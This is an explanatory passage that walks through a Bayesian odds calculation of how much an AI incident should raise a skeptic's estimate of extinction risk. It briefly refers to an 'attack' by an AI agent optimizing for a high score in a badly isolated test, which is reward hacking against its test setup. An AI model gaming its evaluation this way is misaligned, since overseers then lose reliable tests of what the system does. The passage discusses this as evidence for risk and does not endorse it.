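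A calculation shows how far such an incident might reasonably change someone's mind. Suppose a skeptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. She decides that an attack like this is twice as likely in a world where AI eventually kills everyone as in a world where it doesn't. To update her estimate, she multiplies the odds by two:

new odds = 2 × (1 ÷ 49) = 2 ÷ 49, or a probability of about 4%

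Her estimate has doubled, which may be a good reason to support stricter tests, but she still thinks extinction is very unlikely. For the attack to raise her estimate to 50%, it would have to be 49 times as likely in a world that ends in extinction as in one that doesn't. That is hard to believe, because a badly isolated test and an agent optimizing for a high score could produce such an attack in either world.
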